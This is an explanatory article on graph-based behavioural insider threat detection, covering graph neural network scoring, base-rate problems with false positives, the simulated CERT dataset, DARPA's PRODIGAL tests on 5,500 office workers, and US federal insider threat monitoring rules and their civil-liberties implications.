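# Graph-based behavioural threat detection: surveillance, false positives and civil liberties

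## How link and behaviour data become a score for a person

Graph-based behavioural threat detection scores people as possible threats, using records of what they do and whom they have links to. Employers use it to look for staff who steal files or sabotage systems. Security specialists call harm to an organisation by someone with legitimate access to its systems the insider threat. Police forces and intelligence agencies use related methods to look for gunmen, terrorists and spies. Much of the raw material is metadata, which records who communicated, when, where and for how long, but not the content. Some tools also read emails and files. The system gives each person a score and flags anyone above a cut-off for further attention. Much of the trouble in this field starts when someone mistakes a flag for a finding of guilt.

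### From logs to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. Suppose an office keeps logs of logins, emails and web visits. Ana logs in at workstation 12 at 08:55 and emails Ben and Chloe, and Ben visits a job site. An engineer turns every person, machine and website into a node and every log entry into a link. Ana is then one hop from both Ben and Chloe, who have never emailed each other but are two hops apart, through Ana. Each person's node also carries numbers, called features, that summarise their behaviour, such as logins per day, logins at night and emails sent outside the firm.

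Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks for Insider Threat and Fraud Detection* (2019), built a graph like this for a simulated company of 1,000 people. They computed 31 features per person, among them logins outside working hours, connections of removable devices and visits to web pages about WikiLeaks. Email alone produced only 3,556 links and left many employees with none, so the team added links between people who merely behave alike. The strength of the link between persons $i$ and $j$ became

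$$A_{ij} = \omega \cos(F_i, F_j) + (1-\omega)\, C_{ij}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is 1 if the two have direct contact and 0 if they do not, $\cos(F_i, F_j)$ measures how similar their feature lists are, and $\omega$ sets the balance between similarity and contact. The team chose $\omega = 0.8$, which gives similarity up to four times the weight of contact. Every employee had some link to every other. A person in such a graph can have a strong link to a suspect she has never met.

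### Two ways of scoring

Anomaly detection measures how far someone's behaviour departs from a baseline, which can be the person's own past or the behaviour of their peers. If Ana usually sends about 20 emails a day, with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 40 emails is four standard deviations above her usual level, and her anomaly score can be 4. Compared with her peers, 40 emails may be normal if she works in sales. The method needs no examples of past culprits, which is useful because culprits are few and the next one may try something new. Its weakness is that the score doesn't show whether unusual behaviour is harmful. Jiang, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection*, note that a sudden change in a person's pattern of access may come from an intruder moving through the network, a breach of policy or a change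 of role.

In classification, an analyst labels some people as threats and others as harmless, and the software learns which features and links separate the two groups. It then scores everyone else, with accuracy limited by the quality of the labels.

A common classifier for this kind of data is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). It works in layers. In each layer every node collects its neighbours' numbers, combines them with its own and passes the result on:

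$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{1}{c_{ij}}\, h_j^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big)$$

- $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that describes person $i$ at layer $l$; at layer 0 it is the person's features.
- $N_i$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours, with $i$ included.
- $c_{ij}$ is a scaling factor, for instance the number of people in $N_i$, which turns the sum into an average.
- $W^{(l)}$ is a table of weights that the network learns from the labelled examples.
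- $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The usual choice, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone.

An example with three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, shows the effect. Suppose each person has a single feature, a suspicion score from some earlier check. Ana's behaviour is ordinary and her score is 0.1. Ben and Chloe are both flagged and have scores of 0.9. To keep the sums simple, let $W$ be 1 and let $c_{ij}$ be the number of people in the average.

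| Person | Score before | People in the average | Score after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.63 |
| Ben | 0.9 | Ben, Ana | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50 |
| Chloe | 0.9 | Chloe, Ana | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50 |

Ana has done nothing unusual and now has the highest score of the three. With two harmless contacts scoring 0.1 each, she would have stayed at 0.1. Each extra layer extends the reach by one hop, so a second layer would carry Ben's numbers to Chloe.

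A trained network is less crude than this because it learns $W$ from examples, so a suspicious neighbour raises a score only if threats clustered together in those examples. But people usually choose a graph because they already assume that threats cluster. *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) describes the whole procedure as spreading labels from "seed" nodes, whose status is known, to everyone else. In *Influence-Based Mini-Batching for Graph Neural Networks*, Gasteiger, Qian and Günnemann (2022) measure one node's influence on another by how much the second node's output changes when the first node's input changes. In the example, Ben's input affects Ana's score exactly as much as her own does.

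There is still a good argument for using links, because they carry information. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer network that ignored links classified 56% of items correctly on a standard benchmark, while one that used them classified 80% correctly. The 2019 team argued that a detector that looks at each person in isolation will produce more false alarms, since it lacks the context that would explain odd behaviour. Whether that holds for people depends on how often the contacts of real threats are themselves threats, and for most employees this is presumably almost never the case.

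### What the accuracy figures measure

Developers report several figures, and they are easy to confuse. Each one below compares the flags with the truth.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Base rate | Real threats as a share of everyone monitored |
| Detection rate | Correct flags as a share of all real threats |
| False positive rate | False flags as a share of all innocent people (or innocent days, or innocent actions) |
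| Precision | Correct flags as a share of all flags |
| Lift | Precision divided by the base rate: how many times denser in threats the flagged group is than the whole population |
| AUC | The chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent |

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so if real threats are rare, a detector can have an excellent AUC even though almost all of its flags are false.

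Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, misleads even more. The 2019 test set held 170 normal and 30 anomalous users, so software that never flagged anyone would have scored 85%. The GCN with email links alone scored 85.5%. With the similarity links it reached 94.5% and detected 83.3% of the anomalous users. That works out to 25 correct flags, 5 misses and 6 false flags, so about four flags in five were right. But this result depends on 15% of the people in the test being threats, which is not true of any real office.

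### Why rare threats produce mostly false flags

Precision follows from the other figures by Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given a threat into the probability of a threat given a flag. Write $p$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate. A share $p \cdot d$ of the population consists of threats with flags, and a share $(1-p) \cdot f$ consists of innocent people with flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

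$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose an agency monitors 100,000 people, of whom 10 are threats, with a detector that catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of innocents. The detector flags 9 of the threats and about 1,000 of the 99,990 innocents. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are threats, is therefore about 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%.

Detecting more threats would barely improve precision, since even a 100% detection rate would raise it only to 1%. Lowering the false positive rate, $f$, helps much more. For half the flags to be correct, false flags must equal correct ones, so $f$ has to be 9 divided by 99,990, or about 0.009%, roughly a hundredth of the 1% in the example.

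Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the detector missed nothing, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave a third of the alarms wrong. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be right. Studies of power stations and paper mills that he cited suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed missed his target false alarm rate by at least a factor of ten.

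Defenders of these systems can fairly point to lift, which measures how much more common threats are in the flagged group than in the population. In the example, they are about 89 times more common. An analyst who has to search 1,009 people for nine threats is far better off than one who has to search 100,000 for ten. If a second, independent check with the same error rates follows, about 8 correct flags and 10 false ones remain, so close to one in two flags is correct. Axelsson acknowledged that his scenario fits quick attacks better than a long-running impostor, who leaves more traces, and he wrote that nobody had proved the required standard unattainable.

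The reply depends heavily on the checks being independent. If Ana's flag comes from her contacts, a second check that uses the same contacts will flag her again, and the agreement will prove nothing. The reply also depends on how much a flag harms the person flagged. An analyst who glances at a thousand people's logs and closes them does much less harm than an agency that takes away a thousand clearances, or a military classifier that ranks a thousand phone users as possible militants.

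### The test data behind most published results

Companies rarely release real logs of their employees' activity, for reasons of privacy and trade secrecy. Researchers mostly use a simulated substitute, the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made with the company ExactData for a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some papers that use it, including the 2019 GCN paper, call it real-world data. *Bridging the Gap* (2013), by Glasser and Lindauer, describes how they built it. Software generated about 500 days of logins, emails, web visits, file use and device connections for an invented organisation. Each invented employee had friends, a place in the hierarchy, personality traits and a level of job satisfaction, which affected things like punctuality. The makers then added a few scripted crimes to this data. In one script, an employee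 whose group has had layoffs grows angry and uploads documents to Dropbox.

*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reports that version 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 users, while version 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. The hypothetical detector above, with 90% detection and 1% false positives, would have a precision of 87% on the first and 10% on the second, against 0.9% in the population of 100,000. These differences come entirely from the share of insiders in each group. Of the 131 studies reviewed, nearly half used version 4.2 and less than a quarter used 6.2, and Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble". They also found that studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst must read to find one insider, which is the number a buyer would most want.

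The published rates need careful reading, as a graph detector from December 2025 illustrates. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) tested it on versions 5.2 and 6.2 in *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM*. Each node is a single action, such as a login, an email or the opening of a file, coded by type and hour of day. One graph joins actions that follow one another or share a type, and the model learns a second graph from similarities between actions. After the graph convolutional network (GCN) layers, a Bi-LSTM, which reads a sequence both forwards and backwards, takes a run of up to 50 actions with one hidden. It estimates the probability of each possible action in the hidden position. The system flags the actual action if its estimated probability is low.

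The team reports an AUC of 98.62 (out of 100), a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.05 on version 5.2. On version 6.2 the figures are 88.48, 80.15% and 0.15. The false positive rates are fractions, so they mean 5% and 15%. A hurried reader might conclude that the system wrongly flags one employee in twenty, but the rates count single actions, neither people nor days. The paper gives the size of each test set, so the arithmetic is easy to do:

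| | Version 5.2 | Version 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent actions in the test | 17,429 | 74,145 |
| Malicious actions in the test | 33 | 131 |
| Correct flags | 33 | 105 |
| False flags | about 870 | about 11,100 |
| Precision | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Lift | 19 | 5 |

About 96 in 100 flags are wrong on the easier version, and about 99 in 100 on the harder one. The version 5.2 test covered ten employees over six months of 2011 and produced an average of about 87 false flags per employee, or roughly one every two days. A manager who suspected anyone with at least one flag would almost certainly suspect all ten.

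The figures for version 6.2 have a further problem. The team took its data there only from users it identified as insiders, so the 15% describes the ordinary actions of people who at other times did something malicious. No innocent colleague was in the test. (The paper counts 29 such insiders, where Jurišić and Tomičić count five. It also sets a target of 0.09 for the false positive rate on this version and then reports 0.15.)

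These rates are per action, so they can't be applied directly to the example of 100,000 people. If they did hold per person, the detector would flag 10 threats and about 5,000 innocent people at the 5% false positive rate, or 8 threats and about 15,000 innocent people at the 15% rate. The true rates per person could be better or worse, depending on how the operator combines flags on actions into a judgement about a person. The model did outperform earlier ones on the same data. DeepLog, an older detector, caught 82% of malicious actions in version 5.2, with a false positive rate of 19%.

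Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis" problem, and the choice of unit can change which detector looks best. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) scored one set of CERT records both by user-day (one person on one day) and by person. Of 76,622 user-days, 966 were malicious. A version that used only email had the highest precision per user-day, 22.5%, but did worse at identifying the people responsible. Another version produced only 0.42 false positives a day but found almost none of those people.

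A better scoring method cannot make up for what the simulated data leaves out. Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that they had no comparable real data and so set most of the parameters ad hoc. Their logs were much cleaner than the real ones that the DARPA programme later worked with. Tests on simulated logs can show that a detector finds the users in the top 0.1% for use of USB drives, but not that such users are more likely to be malicious, because the makers scripted the malicious behaviour themselves. The simulated links between users are a particular weakness. In a later version, the friendships followed the statistical patterns of real social networks, but once the makers added reporting lines and project teams, the combined communication graph no longer did. A detector that relies on who talks to whom is therefore learning from unrealistic patterns.

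Newer simulations suggest that CERT is also too easy. *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (Help Net Security, 2025) describes Chimera, a system in which language-model agents play both honest and dishonest employees. The developers' project page, *Dataset and Source Code*, reports that existing detectors average an F1 score of 0.83 on Chimera's logs and 0.99 on CERT's (F1 combines precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect). Because both datasets are simulated, a more convincing test is to hide invented crimes in the records of real office workers, as Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues did in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*.

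### Dual use

Even a detector that works well raises the worry of dual use, meaning that it can serve a harmful aim as readily as the one its makers had in mind. Graph detectors are very easy to repurpose. A classifier is trained on labels of 1 and 0, and its update rule is the same whether an operator puts a 1 beside convicted spies or beside everyone whom the police photographed at last year's march. Anomaly detection does not even need labels. The 2025 survey describes a loose group of nodes whose internal links suddenly multiply as a possible sign of collusion. A spy ring could produce that pattern, but so could employees organising a strike or a protest network in the week before a demonstration.

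Gasteiger and colleagues developed a technique that runs trained graph networks up to 130 times faster than earlier methods of similar accuracy. In their ethics statement, they write that such methods have many good uses but can also enable mass surveillance, and that a government could use them to "detect emerging resistance networks in totalitarian regimes". They also warn that in democracies, if companies base credit ratings or college admissions on data about people's connections, a person's surroundings will determine even more of her life than they do now, and she will find it very hard to work out why. Yumlembam and colleagues recommend narrower monitoring, regular audits and a way for employees to contest a flag. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the operator's willingness to follow them.

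That leaves two harms that call for different remedies. The first is error, as when the detector flags Ana as a possible spy because of Ben and Chloe. Fewer false positives would help her, and so would an analyst who checks where the score came from. The second is repurposing, which means using a detector or its data for an aim other than the one that justified it. Suppose Ana is organising a union and her employer uses the spy detector to find organisers. The flag is then correct, and a more accurate detector makes her position worse. A limit on use could protect her, such as purpose limitation, the legal rule that data collected for one aim may be used for another only on specified grounds.

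Sharing between agencies can cause both harms at once. Suppose Ana's employer passes her flag to a second agency without noting that it rests on her contacts. The second agency records the flag as a fact about Ana and uses it for its own purposes. At the next update, her score raises the scores of everyone she writes to.

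## PRODIGAL: a detector tested on 5,500 office workers

In October 2010 DARPA asked researchers for software that could spot insiders becoming a threat before they did any damage. The resulting programme, Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), cost $35 million and ran from 2011 to 2014. DARPA hoped to detect, for example, a soldier in good mental health becoming homicidal or suicidal, or a government employee leaking classified files. It had in mind Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, and Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who passed secret documents to WikiLeaks in 2010.

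ADAMS funded both the simulated CERT logs and tests on real logs. One of its projects was PRODIGAL (Proactive Discovery of Insider Threats Using Graph Analysis and Learning), which began with a budget of $9 million. The defence contractor SAIC, which became Leidos in 2013, built it with four universities. The plan was to show counterintelligence staff the five most serious threats each day.

The research soon moved away from the case of the homicidal soldier. PRODIGAL's data came from office workers, and none of the invented crimes in its tests ended in a killing. In *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning (PRODIGAL)*, Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips (2017) list a detector called Rager, for employees whose messages turn abusive or threatening, but no matching test case.

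### What the software recorded

The main account of PRODIGAL is *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues. A monitoring program called SureView ran on the workstations of about 5,500 people at a company the researchers are not allowed to name. It recorded logins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, print jobs, web addresses and running programs, producing about 1,000 records per person per day, or 5.5 million in total. The company used SureView, a Raytheon product that later passed to Forcepoint, to monitor everyone, while other customers used it to watch particular suspects or kinds of action.

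The basic unit was the user-day, one person's activity on one day. With advice from a retired US intelligence operations officer, the team summarised each user-day in over 100 features, such as the number of attachments sent, the number of workstations logged onto, and the ratio of file events on removable drives to all file events. The team tried several baselines and got the best results by ranking each day against the same person's other days. If Ana copies three files to a USB stick on Tuesday and none on any other day that month, Tuesday ranks highest for that feature, even though three files is a small number for the firm.

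PRODIGAL also used graphs built from the logs. The email graph linked people, addresses, computers and messages. The printer graph linked people who used the same printers, the web graph linked people to sites, and the login graph linked them to machines. PRODIGAL used these graphs to identify each person's peers, since the official organisation chart may be a poor guide. Its community-detection method starts with each node in its own group, scores every link, merges the groups joined by the strongest links, and repeats until the scores settle. The system can then compare a person's behaviour with that of their group. The team also suggested looking at people who connect two communities, to find "shifting allegiances".

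### From a flagged person to her contacts

Seed-set expansion puts the graph to a more worrying use. An analyst supplies one or more flagged people, the seeds, and the software adds the people who belong with them. At each step it adds whoever most increases modularity, a measure of how much denser the links inside a group are than chance would predict. In the textbook version, adding a person to the group changes modularity by

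$$\Delta Q = \frac{e}{m} - \frac{k\,K}{2m^2}$$

Here $e$ is the number of links between the person and the group, $k$ is the person's total number of links, $K$ is the total for the group's members, and $m$ is the number of links in the whole graph. Suppose Ben is the seed and has 20 links, in a graph of 1,000 links. Ana has 10 links, one of them to Ben, so adding her changes modularity by 0.001 − 0.0001, a gain. A helpdesk worker with 200 links, one of them to Ben, would change it by 0.001 − 0.002, a loss. Both have the same contact with Ben, but the software adds Ana because she has fewer other contacts.

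The team had a sensible reason to build this, since real conspirators talk to each other and may not all stand out individually. But Reardon and colleagues report that it never became a primary detector, although it looked promising as an aid to analysts. They did integrate a related method, belief propagation, which raises the scores of flagged people who are linked to each other and lowers the scores of isolated ones. This improved one algorithm's rankings by up to 60%. The method should spare a loner with odd habits, but it should also increase suspicion of a project team that works late and copies files together before a deadline, because each member's flag will raise the others' scores.

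### Learning what normal looks like

One of the most accurate general-purpose methods was relational pseudo-anomaly detection, or RPAD. Its trick is to turn anomaly detection, which has no labelled examples, into classification, which needs them:

1. Take a sample of real user-days and treat all of them as normal.
2. Make an equal number of fake days. For each feature, draw a value at random from the values seen in the real data, independently of the other features.
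3. Train a classifier to tell real days from fake ones.
4. For any day $x$, combine the classifier's answer with the known frequency of such days among the fakes. A day that comes out as rare gets a high anomaly score.

The last step follows from Bayes' rule. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, then

$$p_{\text{real}}(x) = p_{\text{fake}}(x) \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

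Suppose that people work late on 10% of days and copy many files to a USB drive on 10% of days, but do both on only 0.1% of days. The fake data would combine the two on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of days. Among days with both, there is therefore one real example for every ten fakes, so $c$ is 1/11 and the odds are 1/10. Multiplying the odds by the 1% frequency in the fake data gives the true frequency, 0.1%. Counting would be simpler with only two features, but the team used 83, so almost every day is a unique combination, and the classifier provides a way to estimate how unusual it is.

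Like other anomaly scores, RPAD's doesn't measure intent, so someone who finishes a bid at midnight and takes it to a client on a USB drive gets the same score as someone who steals it. The reasons for a score can also be very hard to follow. When the team removed the 29 features that varied least, RPAD's AUC (its chance of ranking a malicious day above an innocent one) fell from 0.970 to 0.793. Much of its performance came from combinations of individually weak signals. The team took this as an argument against relying on analysts who watch a few obvious indicators, but it also makes a flag harder for an analyst to check and for an employee to contest.

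### The test of September and October 2012

Wallnau and colleagues described how the test hid invented crimes in real records. CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group that made the simulated logs, led the red team (a group that plays the attacker) that wrote the crimes. The team picked real employees who fitted each role, added fake malicious actions to their genuine activity, and released the answers only after PRODIGAL's scores had been submitted.

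Thirteen users accounted for 98 user-days of malicious activity in September, and six users accounted for 44 in October. Nearly all of this activity belonged to one plot, in which three colleagues collude over email and instant messages to steal company secrets and start a rival firm. The researchers counted everything the real employees did as innocent. They argued that malicious insiders are rare enough to make this safe, which seems right, though any actual thief the detector flagged among the 5,500 would have counted as a false positive.

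The team ran 484 experiments. The table shows how many malicious user-days three of the detectors placed near the top of their lists.

| Detector, month | AUC | Malicious user-days in the data | In top 50 | In top 100 | In top 500 | In top 1,000 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, September | 0.970 | 98 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 72 |
| RPAD, October | 0.979 | 44 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 37 |
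| Ambitious Leader, September | 0.806 | 98 | 9 | 12 | 43 | 46 | 48 |
| Ambitious Leader, October | 0.789 | 44 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Grid-based outliers, September | 0.301 | 98 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ambitious Leader was a detector for ringleaders who recruit others to steal a few files each. *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities* (Young, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) explains that it added each person's file activity to that of everyone with whom that person exchanged instant messages. It then compared the person with people whose files looked like a manager's, and counted certain phrases in the messages. Ana's score could therefore rise because her correspondents had copied files.

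This detector did much better than RPAD at the very top of the list, but it had some luck. Its designers had not seen the red team's script, but they had taken their scenarios from the same book of CERT case studies as the red team, and the plot in these two months happened to be very close to the one they had prepared for. Even so, it ignored 33 of September's 98 malicious user-days altogether because they didn't fit its assumptions.

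### A high AUC and a mostly wrong list

An AUC of 0.970 means that a malicious user-day outranks, on average, 97% of innocent ones. The data set held about 130,000 user-days, so an average of about 3,900 innocent ones (3%) ranked above each malicious one.

This is why most of the user-days on RPAD's list were innocent. To catch 72 of the 98 malicious user-days in September, an analyst would have had to review 5,000, of which 4,928 were innocent, a precision of about 1.4%. The same list has a lift of about 19 over picking days at random and a false positive rate under 4%. The AUC averages over the whole ranking, nearly all of which no analyst will ever look at.

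The grid-based detector, which looked for odd combinations of two file counts, had an AUC of 0.301, worse than random guessing, because it gave most malicious days no useful score. Yet its top 100 cases included five malicious days, against two for RPAD. Anyone choosing between the two by AUC would pick RPAD, despite its worse results in the top 100.

The original plan of five threats a day comes to roughly 100 a month. About 2 of September's 100 would have been right with RPAD, and about 12 with Ambitious Leader, belonging to five of the 13 insiders. Ambitious Leader did best in the top 50, where its precision of 18% was far better than most of the figures in this field, but 41 of the 50 entries were still wrong.

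The counts above are of days, but one of the other methods ranked people by their whole month, which better shows how many colleagues a search would affect. In October it placed the six insiders at positions 30, 90, 100, 138, 166 and 228 among about 5,500 users. Its AUC was 0.981, the highest of all the methods, but an analyst would have had to examine 222 innocent people to find all six insiders.

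### What the next layer has to read

Senator and colleagues describe the scores as the first stage of a layered process, "leading to further data acquisition and analysis", and never claimed that such a list was fit to act on. If malicious days start at 0.07% of the total and each of three stages has a lift of 10, their share rises to 0.7%, then 7%, then 70%. Reardon and colleagues report that in 85% of the inserted cases the highest-ranked malicious day had a lift above 10, and conclude that the first stage is good enough for the purpose.

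The analyst also doesn't need to find every malicious day, because one good lead may be enough to uncover the rest of the plot. Young, Memory and colleagues note in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (2014) that the first malicious day ranked 17th for one of October's two groups of conspirators and 13th for the other, out of about 150,000. Clearing 16 innocent days to catch a gang of thieves seems reasonable.

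I think this defence is partly right, but the numbers make it look stronger than it is. Positions 17 and 13 come from whichever detector did best once the answers were known. The analyst also doesn't know that the seventeenth case is the real one, so she has to investigate each of the first 16 thoroughly enough to clear it. And the red team supplied criminals every month, whereas a real firm of this size may have no thief in most months, and the list will be just as long.

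Reardon and colleagues tested one simple second layer, which looks for people who rank high on several days in a month. They tried about 300 such rules on 21 months of data. For an imitation of Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the files of the US National Security Agency, the best rule was "in the top 5 on at least three days". It picked out only the insider from 4,124 people. For an imitation of Manning, one of the cases that had prompted the programme, the best rule produced a list of 959 people out of 5,729, with one insider on it. That is a lift of about 2. In both cases the team chose the best rule afterwards, knowing who the insiders were, which a company's analyst could not do.

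The red team also planted harmless decoys. One was an employee who reads research papers and emails them home. His lift was 23 under the best rule for his case, compared with an average of 11 for the colleagues who steal secrets to found a rival firm. A person organising a farewell lunch had a lift of 12. There was only one example of each decoy, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that this second layer still measured unusualness and not malice. Reardon and colleagues also noticed that many of the people who repeatedly ranked high seemed to be system administrators, whose ordinary work looks unusual compared with everyone else's.

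To tell the lunch organiser from the thief, someone has to find out what each was doing, which Senator and colleagues acknowledge often takes personnel records, project assignments, working hours and locations. In 2013, Young and colleagues planned to analyse emails for resentment, detachment and "personal distress". By 2014, one detector looked for signs of growing anxiety in people's working hours and messages, and another looked for open hostility to the organisation or a shrinking number of contacts.

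The red team's scripts illustrate what an analyst would come across. In one, an employee stops taking medication for paranoid schizophrenia and tells colleagues that the firm is having him followed, then resigns and deletes files. Others involve a relative's medical treatment and an improper relationship between two employees. An analyst has to read about illness, money and love affairs to tell the dangerous cases from the merely sad ones, and most of the people she reads about will have done nothing wrong. RPAD's September list had 68 innocent user-days for every malicious one. Layers reduce the number of people who are accused, but each layer means closer scrutiny of everyone the previous one flagged.

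The team's work on explanations could lessen this. PRODIGAL can list the features that contributed most to a score, so an analyst might see that a flag rests on a burst of printing and close the case without opening any messages. It isn't known how often the list would be enough to close a case.

### Sixteen months of data

*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), the follow-up by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, covers September 2012 to February 2014, with 54 inserted cases of 28 different plots. No single detector was best throughout, and an operator can't know in advance which crime will occur, so the team merged 40 detectors into one score. The software first builds a consensus from the top 1% of each detector's list. It starts with the detector that agrees best with this consensus, then adds detectors that differ from those already chosen, as long as agreement with the consensus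 does not fall. It averages the chosen detectors to produce the final score.

This combined score had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for each month's best single detector. In two of the 16 months it fell about 13% short of the best. It did equally well on the later plots, many of which the designers had not anticipated, and it usually beat the detectors made for specific crimes. But 0.85 is well below the first paper's 0.979, and it means that, on average, about 15% of innocent user-days, or over 20,000 a month, rank above a malicious one.

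Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that AUC may be a poor measure when the targets are so rare. They add that they cannot measure the true precision or false alarm rate, because nobody knows what the real employees were doing. These figures matter most to the people under surveillance, and they were still unknown after more than five years of work.

### Hashed names and a closed laboratory

For the research, the company replaced names and other identifying details with random codes, and the team worked on the data in a closed facility. Senator and colleagues say they had permission to use the data, but do not say whether the employees gave it or only their employer. The staff's records, which the company's security personnel already used for routine monitoring, were now also used in a military research programme.

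Codes of this kind give people some protection from a curious researcher. But each person keeps the same code throughout, because otherwise there would be no graph to analyse, so someone who knew the office could probably still recognise the one employee who writes to every head of department on Monday mornings.

The codes offer no protection once the system is in use, because a security officer has to know who was flagged to act on it. Reardon and colleagues describe a separate "operational test environment" that received the company's data "with no anonymization". The researchers had no access to it, but security staff were to review the highest-scoring days there and send them their verdicts. According to Goldberg and colleagues, this version loaded new data every day and rescored the staff every week. It contained no invented criminals, so every person on its lists was a real employee,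 but the 2017 paper gives no results from it. Goldberg and colleagues wrote that the system was by then on its way to operational users.

Neither the codes nor the closed laboratory restricts what an operator may look for. The red team's catalogue of threats includes an employee who finds a list of 12 planned dismissals on a printer and warns his colleagues. It also includes a system administrator who copies a document about a secret government surveillance programme after his superiors reprimanded him for reporting a security flaw. An employer would call both of them insider threats, though some of the 12 people facing dismissal might not see the first employee that way.

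## Scoring employees: the FBI's monitoring suite and Microsoft's products

PRODIGAL was a research project, but US agencies that handle secrets have to run insider threat programmes. President Barack Obama required this in October 2011, the year after Manning's disclosures, with *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). The order covers every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network, everyone with access to one, including contractors, and all classified information on those networks. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which the attorney general and the director of national intelligence jointly lead. The task force writes minimum standards for the programmes and checks whether agencies meet them.

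### What the US rules require

Obama issued the standards in November 2012. His covering memorandum, *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, names espionage and violent acts among the threats. SecurityWeek noted at the time that the White House had published the memorandum but not the standards. The standards are now public, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains all 26. By 2024 the task force had followed the progress of more than 97 agencies.

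On classified networks, an agency must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, copy the full content of emails and chats, and keep copies of the files a person handles. Software alerts an analyst when someone's activity matches a rule set by the programme. The analysts must also have access to security files, travel records, polygraph reports and personnel files. The task force's list of useful personnel records includes complaints about lateness, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints, so reporting discrimination may add to an employee's own file. The task force also suggests border crossings, credit reports and some social media for agencies that want more data.

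The task force advises agencies to reassure their staff that the programmes "do not target individuals". The guide quotes the official definition of user activity monitoring, which is the ability to observe and record "the actions and activities of an individual, at any time". Both statements can be true of a system that records everybody, but employees may not find that reassuring.

To protect privacy, programmes must consult lawyers and privacy officials, train their analysts in privacy law, restrict access to the data and submit to oversight reviews. The guide lists other protections only as best practices, including deleting sensitive information after a fixed period unless someone has linked it to a threat, and having a person review a case before it harms the employee.

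Section 7(e) of the order bars the programmes from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But under section 7(i), the order gives nobody a right that a court can enforce, so an employee who believes her agency has broken 7(e) has to rely on another law. In 2011, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), open-government groups welcomed the order's privacy duty on agencies but wanted it to explicitly bind the new task force and the other central bodies too.

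### How a flag reaches other agencies

Many agencies have no classified network of their own and use another agency's. The agency that owns the network must install the monitoring software and share the findings under a written agreement. The National Insider Threat Task Force acknowledges that the agency using the network knows its staff and their work better than the owner does, and recommends giving it direct access to the results. For example, if an employee downloads 200 files at midnight to meet a deadline, her manager may know the reason, which an analyst in another agency couldn't tell from the download alone.

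The Justice Department offers other federal agencies a monitoring tool, advice on which threats to look for, and real-time monitoring by its own insider threat analysts, according to its web page *Insider Threat Monitoring and Analytics*. This makes sense for a small agency that could never staff its own team of analysts. But the department also prosecutes leaks and includes the FBI, so it may be monitoring the staff of an agency it could later investigate.

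Agencies also share flags and files in other ways. A 1994 law requires them to tell the FBI immediately of any sign that someone may have passed classified information to a foreign power. Some programmes are arranging to exchange insider threat data on people who used to work at another agency or applied for a job there, so Ana's next employer could learn that she had been flagged. An amended order on vetting permits agencies to reuse background investigations for insider threat work. The Defense Department has a central office, DITMAC, that combines monitoring data with personnel, security and law enforcement records, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts and budgets.

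Pooling records can help an employee who has been flagged. A personnel file may explain an odd login, allowing an analyst to close the case without an interview. But the file may also record a garnished salary or an old reprimand, which an already suspicious analyst can easily read as a motive.

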